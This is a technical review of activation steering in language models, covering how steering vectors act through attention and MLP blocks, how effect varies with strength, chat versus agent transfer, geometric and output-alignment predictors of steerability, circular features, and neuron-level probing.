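An instruction in the prompt also changes the model's activations, so researchers can compare its effect with that of a steering vector. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) ran models on the same response with and without an instruction to show some trait, such as sycophancy, and computed the difference in activations at each token. The instruction changed the activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Neither adding a constant vector nor giving every token the same coordinate along *d* reproduces this pattern.

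They therefore let the strength depend on the activation:

h → h + α·max(0, h·w + c)·z

Here *z* is the steering vector, and *w* and *c* determine how strongly to steer each token. If *h·w* + *c* is negative, the token isn't steered. Heyman and Vandeputte trained *z*, *w* and *c* together to make the steered activations match those the instruction produces. The table shows how strongly three models expressed the target traits when researchers steered one layer and held the text's coherence at 80 out of 100.

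| Model | Difference in means, constant strength | Learned vector, constant strength | Learned vector, strength varies by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.1 | 79.3 | 91.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.8 | 89.0 | 98.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.8 | 71.6 | 83.3 |

Letting the strength vary added about 10 to 12 points in each model. When the researchers steered every layer instead of one, constant strength did almost as well as varying strength, except in Llama-3.2-3B, where it did slightly better.

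The difference was much larger for instructions about the format of a response. With one version of the training, steering a single layer of Gemma-2-9B produced the requested format 13.4% of the time with constant strength and 66.1% with varying strength. Heyman and Vandeputte fixed the overall strength at 1 in this test instead of tuning it, which may have put the constant vector at a disadvantage. For some formats, steering along one direction had little of the instruction's effect at any strength.

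Steering one layer often made its activations less similar to those of an instructed model than they were without steering. The activations became more similar in later layers, so a vector can end up having much the same effect as an instruction even if its initial effect is quite different.

### What happens after the vector enters the stream

An added vector can reach the unembedding directly or act through later attention heads and MLP blocks. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) measured how much of the effect passes through each route. The paper studied one behaviour from safety training in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, and added the vector at every token position.

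The vector could change which tokens an attention head attends to, or what information the head copies from the same tokens. To distinguish these effects, Cheng and colleagues ran each model without steering, saved either the attention weights or the values that heads copy, and inserted them at every step of a steered run. In two further tests, they subtracted the vector only from the inputs that heads use to compute values, or only from the inputs to the MLP blocks.

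| What the researchers blocked | Average loss of the steering effect |
|---|---|
| All changes in where heads attend | 8.83% |
| All changes in the values heads copy | 64.00% |
| The vector's direct effect on those values | 47.00% |
| The vector's direct effect on MLP blocks | 45.17% |

The percentages don't add up to 100 because the routes overlap, since a change in one head's output can affect later heads and MLP blocks. But the vector clearly acted much more through what heads copied than through where they attended.

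Arithmetic explains part of this result. Suppose the steering vector adds the same vector *u* to the value at every position. A head's attention weights *Aᵢⱼ* sum to one, so the sum it computes becomes:

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(vⱼ + u) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ + u

The head passes on *u* wherever it attends. Its attention weights come from comparing a query at the current position with a key at each earlier one. Adding the same vector to every key shifts all the scores for a given query by the same amount, which the softmax cancels. Steering can still change the weights through the query, and normalisation and position encoding make the cancellation inexact. The argument also doesn't apply to a vector added at a single token, because heads must attend to that token to pick it up.

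Cheng and colleagues then searched for a circuit that carries the steering effect. About 10% of the connections after the steered layer recovered 85% of the effect, whereas random circuits twice that size recovered less than 10%. Vectors learned by gradient descent used largely the same circuits as the difference-in-means vector, although they pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. Stoehr and colleagues' steering vectors also pointed in a different direction after each training run. Two vectors that look unrelated may therefore still work in the same way. The evidence on circuits covers only one behaviour and one layer in each model.

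### From no effect to incoherence

As its strength increases, a steering vector typically has little effect at first, then produces the intended behaviour in readable text, and finally makes the text incoherent. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived how the effect varies with strength in a simplified model and checked the result in eleven language models.

Their theory treats a concept as a set of tokens. Steering raises the logits of different tokens at different rates, and the softmax makes the probabilities sum to 1, so one token gains probability only if others lose it. Suppose that "ecstatic", "happy" and "the" are the only possible next tokens. They start with logits of 0, 2 and 4, and each unit of steering strength raises them by 2, 1 and 0.

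| Strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ecstatic" | 2% | 9% | 33% | 67% | 87% |
| "happy" | 12% | 24% | 33% | 24% | 12% |
| "the" | 87% | 67% | 33% | 9% | 2% |

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, in their simplified model, the probability of most tokens rises and then falls as steering gets stronger, and that tokens unrelated to the concept peak earlier. Even a token that expresses the concept can become less likely. When steering toward happiness, for example, the probability of "happy" falls once "ecstatic" becomes dominant. The total probability of tokens that express the concept follows an S-shaped curve. There is therefore a range of steering strengths in which the concept is common but the model still chooses among many words, and beyond that range a few tokens dominate.

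Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. At small strengths, the loss rises with the square of β, so doubling β roughly quadruples the increase in loss. At very large strengths, the loss levels off because normalisation leaves only the direction of the steering vector, and the output no longer depends on the prompt. With the steering vector for "joy" at a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens included "happiness" and "laughter".

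The experiments mostly matched these predictions, though in some cases punctuation became the most likely token before the concept did. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the strength at which the output breaks down, then searching below it for the strongest effect that keeps the loss within a chosen limit. The best strength also varies with the prompt, which is another reason not to use a fixed strength.

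### Models that correct themselves

When the steering strength is near the upper end of the usable range, a model sometimes interrupts its own off-topic answer and starts again. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects while adding an unrelated sparse autoencoder feature at every generated token. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate a probability while being steered towards body positions. It wrote about standing and sitting, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation while the steering continued.

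The researchers tuned the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its responses and improved in 3.8%. The other four models, with 2, 8, 9 and 27 billion parameters, restarted and improved in less than 1%. Without steering, none of the 7,892 responses contained a restart.

Size may not be the reason. The models come from two families with different training, and the researchers steered the largest one earlier, 41% of the way through its layers compared with 48–62% for the others, which left more layers that could counteract the vector. The count includes only explicit restarts, so it misses cases where a model drifts back to the subject without saying so.

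A model can restart just from reading the off-topic text, without detecting the steering vector itself. When McKenzie and colleagues gave that text to an unsteered copy of Llama-3.3-70B as the start of its own response, it restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model on the same questions. Restarting improved the unsteered copy's response about 95% of the time, but the steered model's only about half the time.

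It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic afterwards. With steering still active, continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no earlier text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of the same length as the correction, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The correction's extra benefit may come from its wording or from something inside the model. Ablating 26 features associated with self-correction lowered the rate of successful corrections from 3.8% to 2.8%, while ablating similar random features didn't lower it, so internal features contribute.

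Self-correction is too rare to undo most steering, but it can distort measurements. A score for the whole response combines the steered opening with the corrected text that follows, in proportions that depend on steering strength. In a separate test, successful corrections were most common just below the usual calibrated strength. With weaker steering the model had little to correct, and with stronger steering it couldn't write a coherent correction.

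### Required strength and maximum effect

Two steering curves can differ in the strength they need and in the largest effect they can reach. Studies comparing how well steering works in two settings often use a single number from each, such as the effect at one strength. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) shows that the ratio of these numbers cannot distinguish a difference in required strength from a difference in maximum effect.

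Suppose a vector has a maximum effect of 100% when a model is chatting, and reaches half of that at a strength of 4. The table compares this with two hypothetical cases where the same model works as an agent, using tools to carry out a task in steps. In one case, the vector reaches half its maximum effect at a strength of 6. In the other, it still does so at 4, but the maximum is only 50%.

| Strength | 3 | 5.3 | 12 |
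|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 24% | 76% | 99% |
| Agent that needs more strength | 6% | 38% | 94% |
| Agent with a lower maximum | 12% | 38% | 49% |

At a strength of 5.3, steering has half as much effect in either agent as in chat. Raising the strength would almost fix the problem in the first agent but do very little in the second, and a measurement at 5.3 alone doesn't reveal this difference. The slope of the logit gap over a fixed range of strengths, a common measure of steerability, has a similar weakness because it depends on which part of the curve the range covers.

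Pinto measured the effect of steering on a safety-related behaviour across a range of strengths, testing several open models in both chat and agent settings. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio of the agent effect to the chat effect ranged from 0.067 to 1.108 depending on the strength. An experimenter who tested only one strength could have concluded either that working as an agent almost eliminated the effect or that it slightly increased it. The ratio crossed 1 in all five cases that Pinto could score.

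The strength at the midpoint of the curve is more informative. In Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 4.84 in chat to 5.85 in the agent setting, while in one test of Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 33.0 to 20.6. The fitted maximum effects in the two settings differed by at most 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, but Pinto doesn't conclude that steering can achieve equally much in both, because some curves had reached the end of the scale. The evidence that an agent can need more strength comes only from Llama and is uncertain under a stricter choice of data points.

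Midpoints can also be misleading if the measurements continue into the range where output is incoherent. In one test of OLMo-2-7B as an agent, the effect rose to 0.995 at a strength of 30, then fell to about zero at 43, where almost none of the output was coherent. The curve was fitted to this collapse as well as the rise, which put the midpoint at 37.1 and made the agent appear to need 20 units more strength than the chat model. The halfway point read directly from the data showed the agent needing about 3.6 units less than the chat model, and Pinto excluded the case.

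## Testing whether a behaviour is represented as a linear direction

Subtracting one average activation from another always produces a vector, even if the network doesn't encode the behaviour along it. Predicting whether that vector will steer means keeping three claims apart:

- A probe can read the concept. A probe is a classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, for example to tell true statements from false ones.
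- The concept lies along one direction, so adding it to an input moves the activation roughly the same way each time.
- Moving the activation along that direction changes the output.

Each claim can be true while the next is false.

### Readable, linear and causal

Suppose a network places the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle. A probe that uses two coordinates can read the day perfectly. But no single direction corresponds to "one day later", because the step from Monday to Tuesday points a different way from the step from Thursday to Friday. The difference-in-means method fails here because the seven steps lead back to the starting point and therefore average to zero.

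*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent days and months in circular arrangements. It also reports evidence that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such arrangements for calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day two days after Monday.

A concept can also lie along one direction that has no effect on the output. Later layers and the unembedding take in the residual stream through fixed weights, and if those weights map a direction to nearly zero, moving along it changes almost nothing. The signal may be left over from an earlier calculation.

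A linear probe gives only limited evidence for a shared direction. If researchers train one on 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each, some direction will almost certainly separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Testing the probe on new examples removes this problem, but doesn't show that later layers use the direction.

### Three geometric scores

Researchers can check how consistent a direction is before steering with it. Take *n* pairs of examples that differ in the behaviour. For pair *i*, let Δᵢ be the activation with the behaviour minus the activation without it, and let μ be the average of these differences, which is the difference-in-means vector. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between μ and the individual differences:

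agreement = (1/n) Σᵢ (μ·Δᵢ) / (‖μ‖‖Δᵢ‖)

It is 1 if every difference points the same way and near 0 if they scatter.

The discriminability index, d′, uses only the coordinates of the activations along μ:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

Here *m*₊ and *m*₋ are the average coordinates of the two sets, and *s*₊² and *s*₋² are their variances. A high d′ means the two sets overlap little along the steering direction.

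The signal-to-noise ratio compares the length of μ with the variation in every direction:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

Tr Σ⁺ is the variance of the activation across the examples with the behaviour, summed over all its entries, and Tr Σ⁻ is the same sum for the examples without it.

The scores can disagree sharply. In this example the activations have two entries:

| Pair | Without the behaviour | With the behaviour |
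|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (4, 0) |
| 2 | (3, 30) | (7, 30) |
| 3 | (6, 60) | (10, 60) |

Every difference is (4, 0), so agreement is a perfect 1. But the two sets overlap along μ, because pair 3 is at 6 without the behaviour while pair 1 is only at 4 with it, and d′ is 4/√6, or about 1.6. The second entry is unrelated to the behaviour, but it varies so much that the signal-to-noise ratio is only 16/1,212, or 0.013. If the second entry were always 0, the ratio would be 1.33 and the other two scores would stay the same.

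### How well separation predicts steering

The search for such scores began when Tan, Chanin and Lynch found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) that some behaviours are much easier to steer than others, and that the differences depend mostly on the dataset rather than the model.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for an explanation of this unreliability in the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The study used 36 datasets of questions with two possible answers. One dataset tests for short-sightedness by asking, for example, whether the model would prefer $10 now or $100 after a week. For each dataset, Braun appended each answer in turn to the question, recorded the layer 13 activation at that answer, built a steering vector from 250 pairs of activations and steered the model on 500 other questions.

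Steering moved the logit gap the wrong way on about a third of the questions, though the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Datasets with higher directional agreement and d′ had a larger average steering effect and fewer reversals. Braun also tried seven kinds of training prompt, some with instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors often pointed in different directions, but no kind of prompt was clearly best, and they tended to work well on the same datasets. Better prompts therefore seem unlikely to make steering work for a behaviour that steers badly. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), an earlier workshop paper on the same experiments, concludes that steering is unreliable when the model has no coherent direction for the behaviour.

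Part of the link with effect size may come from the method. Braun added each vector at its original length, and the differences between activations were larger in the more steerable datasets, so the same multiplier gave those datasets a bigger push. The link with reversals is harder to explain this way, since making a vector longer doesn't change the direction of the push.

Braun also trained linear classifiers on the activations. In the least steerable datasets, the two sets overlapped heavily along μ but hardly at all along the classifiers' directions. Braun measured this overlap on the same 1,000 activations used for training, so the classifiers could probably have separated random labels too. The result is therefore only weak evidence that a behaviour can be readable but not steerable.

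Bhattarai and Alhanai extended the comparison in September 2026 to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. For each combination of dataset and layer, they tested how well several scores predicted steerability, measured by the slope of the logit gap. The signal-to-noise ratio was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.76 (58% of the variance). The correlation was still 0.74 after they controlled for either the dataset or the layer. Directional agreement predicted steerability almost as well. The number of dimensions that the difference vectors fill predicted very little. This is some evidence that multi-dimensional behaviours don't explain poor steering in general, though their estimate of that number is fairly crude.

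To find out what the signal-to-noise ratio measures, they built artificial activations by adding a multiple of a known direction to a random selection of other features. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely μ matched the true direction, −0.33 with the number of other features active at once, and almost zero with how much the features overlapped.

Simple statistics account for much of this. If the examples are independent and *n* is the number in each set, random variation adds an error to μ with an expected squared length of (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)/*n*. In a space with many dimensions, almost all of this error is at right angles to the true direction, so:

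(cosine similarity of μ with the true direction)² ≈ n × SNR / (n × SNR + 1)

At a ratio of 0.01, the cosine similarity is about 0.71 with 100 examples per set and about 0.95 with 1,000. So a low ratio may only mean that the researchers need more examples. Sample size was probably not the main problem in Braun's data, because vectors built from 150 pairs usually had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector built from 500.

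The artificial test can't show whether real behaviours have a true direction, because it assumes one. The results from real models are only correlations. None of these studies changed how well the activations were separated to see whether steering improved, and Bhattarai and Alhanai accept that something else could cause both better separation and better steering. Their datasets, like Braun's, have fixed answers, so the results don't show whether the steered model could still write fluent text.

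*Look Before You Steer* found that how closely other features crowd around a sparse autoencoder feature's direction predicted how steerable that feature was. How often the feature was active alongside others was not a reliable predictor.

### Alignment with the output

The geometric scores describe only the activations. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, April 2026) instead tests whether the network's own output matrix can already detect the concept. Its method, the Linear Accessibility Profile, takes three measurements at each layer.

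The logit lens measures linear accessibility without any training. It applies the network's final normalisation and unembedding to an intermediate state, as if the network stopped there. The score is the share of prompts for which the correct answer then has the highest logit.

The next measurement repeats this after a small trained network *f* has corrected the state:

h → h + f(h)

If accuracy is much higher with the correction, information about the answer is available at that layer, but not in a form the unembedding can use. Billa calls this difference in accuracy the probe gap. The last measurement, perturbation sensitivity, is how much the logits change after a tiny random push. High sensitivity suggests steering will have unpredictable effects.

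The two accuracy scores sort concepts into three groups:

| Accuracy with correction | Linear accessibility | Billa's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The concept is absent, and no steering method can work |
| High | Low | The concept is present but not aligned with the output, so a difference-in-means vector fails |
| High | High | The concept is aligned with the output, and a difference-in-means vector works |

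Billa tested Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, on five kinds of prompt: arithmetic, geography, sequences, word changes and analogies. Linear accessibility was zero in layers 0 to 15 for all five and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. The corrected score rose much earlier for some of them, reaching 91% by layer 5 for sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday".

The gap doesn't establish that concepts in the middle group are nonlinearly encoded, as Billa describes them. The trained network could also be rotating a linear signal to align with the unembedding. At early layers it might be computing the answer itself, since it would only have to learn which day follows Wednesday. A low corrected score doesn't prove that a concept is absent either, because another probe might find it.

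The main test used 24 pairs of opposites or categories, such as hot and cold or Europe and Asia, with similar prompts and balanced answers. For each pair, Billa steered towards one answer and measured how much its probability rose. Across five models, the rank correlation between a concept's peak accessibility and its largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91. Scores from one model also predicted steering in another, which fits Tan and colleagues' finding that steerability depends mostly on the dataset.

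Concepts with neither accessibility nor a steering effect contribute a lot to these correlations. Among concepts with a peak above 0.1 (9 to 14 per model), the correlation was still 0.84 to 0.93 in three of the models but only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B.

### Why alignment should predict steering

If the layers after the steered one change little, the readout is roughly linear in the steering vector *d*:

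C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

*C* stands for normalisation followed by the unembedding. The effect of steering is then *C*(*d*), the scores that the steering vector itself assigns to every token. If the target token ranks near the top of these scores, its probability should rise. Four concepts in Gemma-2-2B illustrate this:

| Concept | Peak accessibility | Largest rise in probability | Target token's rank in C(d) | Length of d |
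|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe or Asia | 0.41 | 0.198 | 3 | 112.5 |
| Solid or liquid | 0.21 | 0.146 | 1 | 117.2 |
| Even or odd | 0.27 | 0.006 | 15,198 | 13.9 |
| Natural or artificial | 0.00 | 0.000 | 220,916 | 2.4 |

Continent is the clearest success. In Llama-3.1-8B its accessibility peaked at 0.70, and steering raised the probability of the target by 0.77.

Billa's introduction uses parity as an example of a concept with very low accessibility, 0.02, that can't be steered. But in these results parity scores 0.27, higher than solid or liquid, and still barely responds to steering. The score may be misleading, because half the prompts have the answer "even", so a layer that favoured "even" on every prompt would score 0.5 without distinguishing even numbers from odd ones. The steering vector is also very short, so the average activations for even and odd numbers hardly differ. The rank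 of the target token in *C*(*d*) would have predicted the failure, and finding it takes only one extra calculation.

Throughout the comparison, as in Braun's experiments, concepts with short vectors were steered less strongly, so some of the weak effects may reflect the strength of the steering as well as its direction.

### Choosing a layer

Linear accessibility also tends to be higher in layers where steering works better. Across the five kinds of prompt and 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, its rank correlation with the steering effect was 0.78. But both tend to rise towards the end of the network, and when Billa controlled for depth, the correlation was 0.51. The second figure is an ordinary correlation rather than a rank correlation, so the two aren't exactly comparable, but depth clearly explains a large part of the relationship.

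The next table shows how much steering raised the target's probability when different rules chose the layer.

| Prompts | Best layer | Highest accessibility | Second-to-last layer | Best trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

The layer with the highest accessibility was the best layer to steer each time, but only because Billa excluded the final layer, where steering had almost no effect on geography. Always using the second-to-last layer did nearly as well. The better reason to use the accessibility profile is therefore that it predicts which concepts can be steered at all.

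The trained probes were a poor way to choose a layer because they were more than 93% accurate at every layer, including the first ones, where steering had no effect. When accuracy is nearly the same everywhere, small random differences determine which layer scores highest. Billa's explanation is that a probe with 2,304 entries can nearly always find some separating direction. Accuracy may also have been high because only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer, "November". If the probe was trained to identify those prompts, always answering "no" would have been right 98% of the time.

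### Well separated but not aligned

In Billa's experiments, representations were well separated in the middle layers, but steering there did not work. Adding a vector for Paris to prompts about London at layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B left the completions unchanged, while adding it at layer 22 produced completions that placed Big Ben in Paris. This seems to conflict with the many studies that have successfully steered honesty or compassion in the middle of a network or earlier.

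Much of the difference comes from the tasks. In *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), the layer with the highest d′ for short-sightedness in Gemma-2-9B was layer 21 of 42, and steering there raised the share of short-sighted answers from 24% to 98%. The short-sighted answer was "A" on half the questions and "B" on the other half, so a vector that only made "A" more likely would have made short-sighted answers more likely on half the questions and less likely on the rest. The vector must have worked through later layers, which matched the preference to the right letter. This kind of steering doesn't require the vector to align with a particular token, and such alignment wouldn't be useful.

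A fuller test has to include those later layers. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, do this by choosing a set of tokens that express a concept and calculating how a small step *v* changes their total probability *q*:

change in q ≈ σ(Jv) × √(q(1 − q)) × corr(r, Jv)

The matrix *J* converts a small change in the activation into changes in the final logits, accounting for every later layer. *r* is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. The standard deviation σ and the correlation are taken over the vocabulary, with more weight on likely tokens.

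- Capacity, σ(*Jv*), is how much the step changes the relative scores of tokens at all.
- Responsiveness, √(*q*(1 − *q*)), depends on how likely the concept already is. It is 0.5 when *q* is 50% and about 0.1 when *q* is 1%.
- Alignment, corr(*r*, *Jv*), is whether the step favours the concept's tokens over others. If it is negative, the step suppresses the concept.

The formula is exact only for very small steps, but it shows how a direction can separate examples perfectly and still have no useful effect. The direction may have almost no capacity, or it may make the wrong tokens more likely.

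Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Sensitivity was concentrated in a few dozen directions, about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions, and those directions changed with the prompt. The direction that best promoted a concept also varied, so a vector could be well aligned on one prompt and badly aligned on another. While the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens already in the top 2.5%.

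They also found that difference-in-means directions had 26% more capacity than ordinary probes, which can use any direction that helps with classification. Restricting the probes to high-capacity directions was a partial remedy. It improved steering by 17–118%, depending on the model, and reduced detection accuracy by only 3%. An ordinary probe therefore often finds a real signal, but along a direction that has little effect on the rest of the network.

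Steering along some learned directions changes a model's behaviour. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes a direction for answer correctness, learned from 200 questions and tested on 617 others. In Qwen2-7B, moving from the lowest to the highest steering strength changed the result by 9.1 percentage points. A random direction changed it by −0.8 points and a direction at right angles to the learned one by −0.3, and neither change was statistically significant. The learned direction's effect also differed from those of the controls in five other models. Experiments like this directly test whether a direction affects behaviour, which no score calculated from activations alone can do.

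### Features with more than one dimension

The days of the week, represented as a circle, are the standard example of a feature that doesn't fit on a line. The 2024 study also suggested that positions between two days represent time continuously, so that late Monday is slightly closer to Tuesday than early Monday is. If so, researchers could steer smoothly by moving activations around the circle instead of along a straight line.

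Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL. They averaged the activations for each day of the week, fitted a closed curve through the seven averages, and moved an early-layer activation around the curve in equal steps. The output hardly changed near each day's average but changed quickly between them, as if the model had seven separate states.

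In Llama, they also found little sign that the model uses the space between the days:

- Adding a clock time to a prompt moved the activation around the circle by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy", which have nothing to do with time, moved it about as far.
- Steering around the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. Steering the same distance along a different direction, at right angles to the circle, changed it by one to two hours.
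- In nearly 50,000 excerpts of ordinary web text, the activations clustered around the seven days and left the gaps empty.

A straight steering vector for "one day later" still fails, because seven separate states arranged in a circle need two dimensions, just as a continuous circle does. But because the states are separate, researchers should set the activation to a day's average, which is a state the model really uses, rather than to a point halfway between two days, which ordinary text doesn't seem to produce. A smooth curve through a handful of averages is weak evidence that the points between them mean anything.

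The results depend on which layer researchers steer. In Llama, moving around the same curve changed the output more smoothly at layer 28 than at layer 2. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim expect late layers to represent the upcoming prediction more than the day itself, and probabilities can shift gradually from one day's name to another even if the representation of the day in earlier layers can't.

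Other concepts may not have a linear representation in any number of dimensions. As Billa notes, Csordás and colleagues found in 2024 that small recurrent networks store sequences in a nonlinear form. It is unclear how common this is for the behaviours people want to steer in large language models. A low d′ or poor directional agreement could result from a curved or multi-dimensional representation, noisy examples, or a concept the model never learned.

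### Predictors on new tasks

Researchers first tried most of these predictors on questions with one-word answers. In November 2026, Hundia and colleagues also tested d′ on longer responses, using five behaviours in three models. They didn't compare it with linear accessibility, which needs a single correct token and so doesn't work for a behaviour such as sycophancy.

A full search over 22 layers and five strengths takes 110 steered runs for each behaviour. Steering only at the layer with the highest d′ takes five runs, and trying the top three layers takes 15. The table shows the median share of the best possible improvement that each shortcut achieved.

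| Source of the steering vector | Top layer | Best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, multiple choice | 83% | 97% |
| Average over a full response | 89% | 100% |
| Last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of a full response | 33% | 90% |

These savings are useful, but the medians obscure some failures. For hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, steering at the top-ranked layer raised multiple-choice success from 36% to only 48%, while steering at the best layer raised it to 80%. The comparison also lacks a simple baseline, such as three random layers or three from the middle of the network, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from d′ and how much from trying several layers.

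Hundia and colleagues then tested whether they could use geometry to tell if steering had worked on an individual example. They ran the steered answer through the model again without steering and checked which side of the midpoint between the two training averages its activation fell on. On multiple-choice questions, this check matched the real outcome almost perfectly for the behaviours with a high d′ (short-sightedness, corrigibility and hallucination), but was close to chance for those with a low d′ (survival instinct and sycophancy). On longer responses, the check was inconsistent, whichever tokens the vector came from.

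Early activations may be more informative for longer text. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (June 2026), Fan, Cheng and colleagues published 1.4 million steered responses covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts and three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. A language model judged whether each response had too little steering, too much or the right amount. Across all the steering strengths they tried, only 11–23% of responses succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector. Surface features such as emojis or capital letters were harder to produce than broader ones such as a caring persona.

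The researchers trained a classifier to predict the steering outcome from the first few tokens, mainly by comparing the model's activations with and without steering. For difference-in-means vectors, it scored about 0.72 out of 1 on concepts it hadn't seen. It recognised at least 87% of cases with too much steering, but often misclassified successful steering as too weak. The direction of the change in activations predicted the outcome better than its size. Using the classifier to choose the steering strength for each prompt achieved about 98% of the success rate of a full search while generating only 11% as many tokens. Unlike d′ or linear accessibility, this method needs short steered runs and a large training set of labelled steered responses.

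The results also give only mixed support to the case against probes. In Qwen3-1.7B, probe directions succeeded less often than difference-in-means vectors (11% compared with 19%), but in the Gemma and Llama models they succeeded slightly more often. In two of the models, probe directions needed multipliers about 20 times as large as difference-in-means vectors did, so a comparison at equal multipliers would have made the probes look ineffective.

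In July 2026, Pinto tested whether linear accessibility could predict how much the required steering strength changes when a model works as an agent instead of chatting. The measure was not designed for this, and across four model families, forecasts based on it had more than 300 times the squared error of always predicting the average change. Pinto doesn't treat this as a refutation of Billa, who made no claim about moving between settings.

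Pinto's own predictor had fitted the same four model families almost perfectly. Before testing another model, Gemma-3-12B, Pinto registered the forecast that it would need a higher steering strength as an agent than in chat. The forecast was wrong, because steering reached half its maximum effect on the agent at 62% of the strength needed in chat.

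## Telling components that drive a behaviour from those that only react to it

A neuron can become active every time a behaviour occurs without helping to cause it. Removing such a neuron, called a readout component, does not change the behaviour, even though a probe trained on its activity would predict the behaviour well. Researchers therefore have to separate readout components from those that drive the behaviour before deciding what to ablate or amplify.

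*Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) proposes a low-compute way to tell MLP neurons that drive a behaviour from those that only react to it, and a rule that uses a single number to choose between ablation, amplification and steering.

### Coupling and response

The method measures a behaviour with a logit gap, which is the average logit of one small set of tokens minus that of another. For sycophancy, the sets are "No" and "Yes". For the choice of language, they are five common Chinese characters and five common English words. Let *w* be the average unembedding vector of the first set minus that of the second, and let *h* be the hidden state after the last layer. Ignoring the final normalisation, the gap is *w·h*, so whatever a neuron writes along *w* adds directly to the gap.

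Each neuron's score is the product of two quantities:

signed importance = c × Δa

The coupling *c* is the dot product of *w* and the vector the neuron writes, and it depends only on the trained weights. The response Δ*a* is the change in the neuron's activation when researchers alter the prompt in a way that should reverse the behaviour, for example by replacing a true premise with a false one. Three made-up neurons show why the score needs both:

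| | Coupling | Activation, original prompt | Activation, altered prompt | Response | Signed importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.01 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 0.06 |
| Neuron 3 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Neurons 1 and 2 react equally strongly, and their activity is equally good evidence of which prompt the model is processing. But neuron 1 changes the gap by 3, while neuron 2 writes almost nothing along *w* and is probably a readout. Neuron 3 contributes to the gap on both prompts, so it can't explain the difference between them.

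Scoring every MLP neuron takes only two runs per prompt, whereas patching them one at a time would take a separate run for each of the 350,208 in Qwen3-4B. Liu and colleagues then test the highest-scoring neurons, usually 50, by ablating them and by patching in their activations from the other kind of prompt. These tests take about 150 more runs, and the whole procedure takes less than ten minutes for a model of this size.

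The coupling covers only a neuron's direct path to the output. A neuron that acts through later attention heads or MLP blocks can have a coupling near zero and still drive the behaviour, like the early head in the "Nobel Peace" circuit. For Gemma models, which normalise each block's output as well as its input, Liu and colleagues instead move the neuron's activation slightly up and down and record how the gap changes. This also captures indirect effects, but it needs extra runs for every neuron.

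A ranking always has a top 50, even if every score is tiny, so a high rank only makes a neuron a candidate. A better check is to add up *c* × *a* over the chosen neurons, which predicts how far the gap should fall when they are all set to zero. In one test on Qwen3-4B, the prediction was within 4% of the measured change. In Llama-3.2-3B, the measured effect was 11–37% larger than predicted, presumably because later layers also responded to the ablation. If the predicted fall is small compared with the gap, the list probably contains readouts or neurons that act indirectly.

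### The last layer's share of the signal

The number behind the rule is the FFN/Skip ratio. FFN, for feed-forward network, is another name for the MLP block, and "skip" refers to the residual stream that bypasses it:

FFN/Skip = |w·(output of the last MLP block)| / |w·(residual stream entering the last layer)|

If the stream has a value of 10 along *w* before the last MLP block and the block adds 6, the ratio is 0.6. If the block adds 1, the ratio is 0.1, because earlier layers had already written most of the signal. The ratio uses absolute values, so a block that subtracts 6 also gets 0.6. The ratio can also be very large when the stream's own value is near zero, even if the block adds little.

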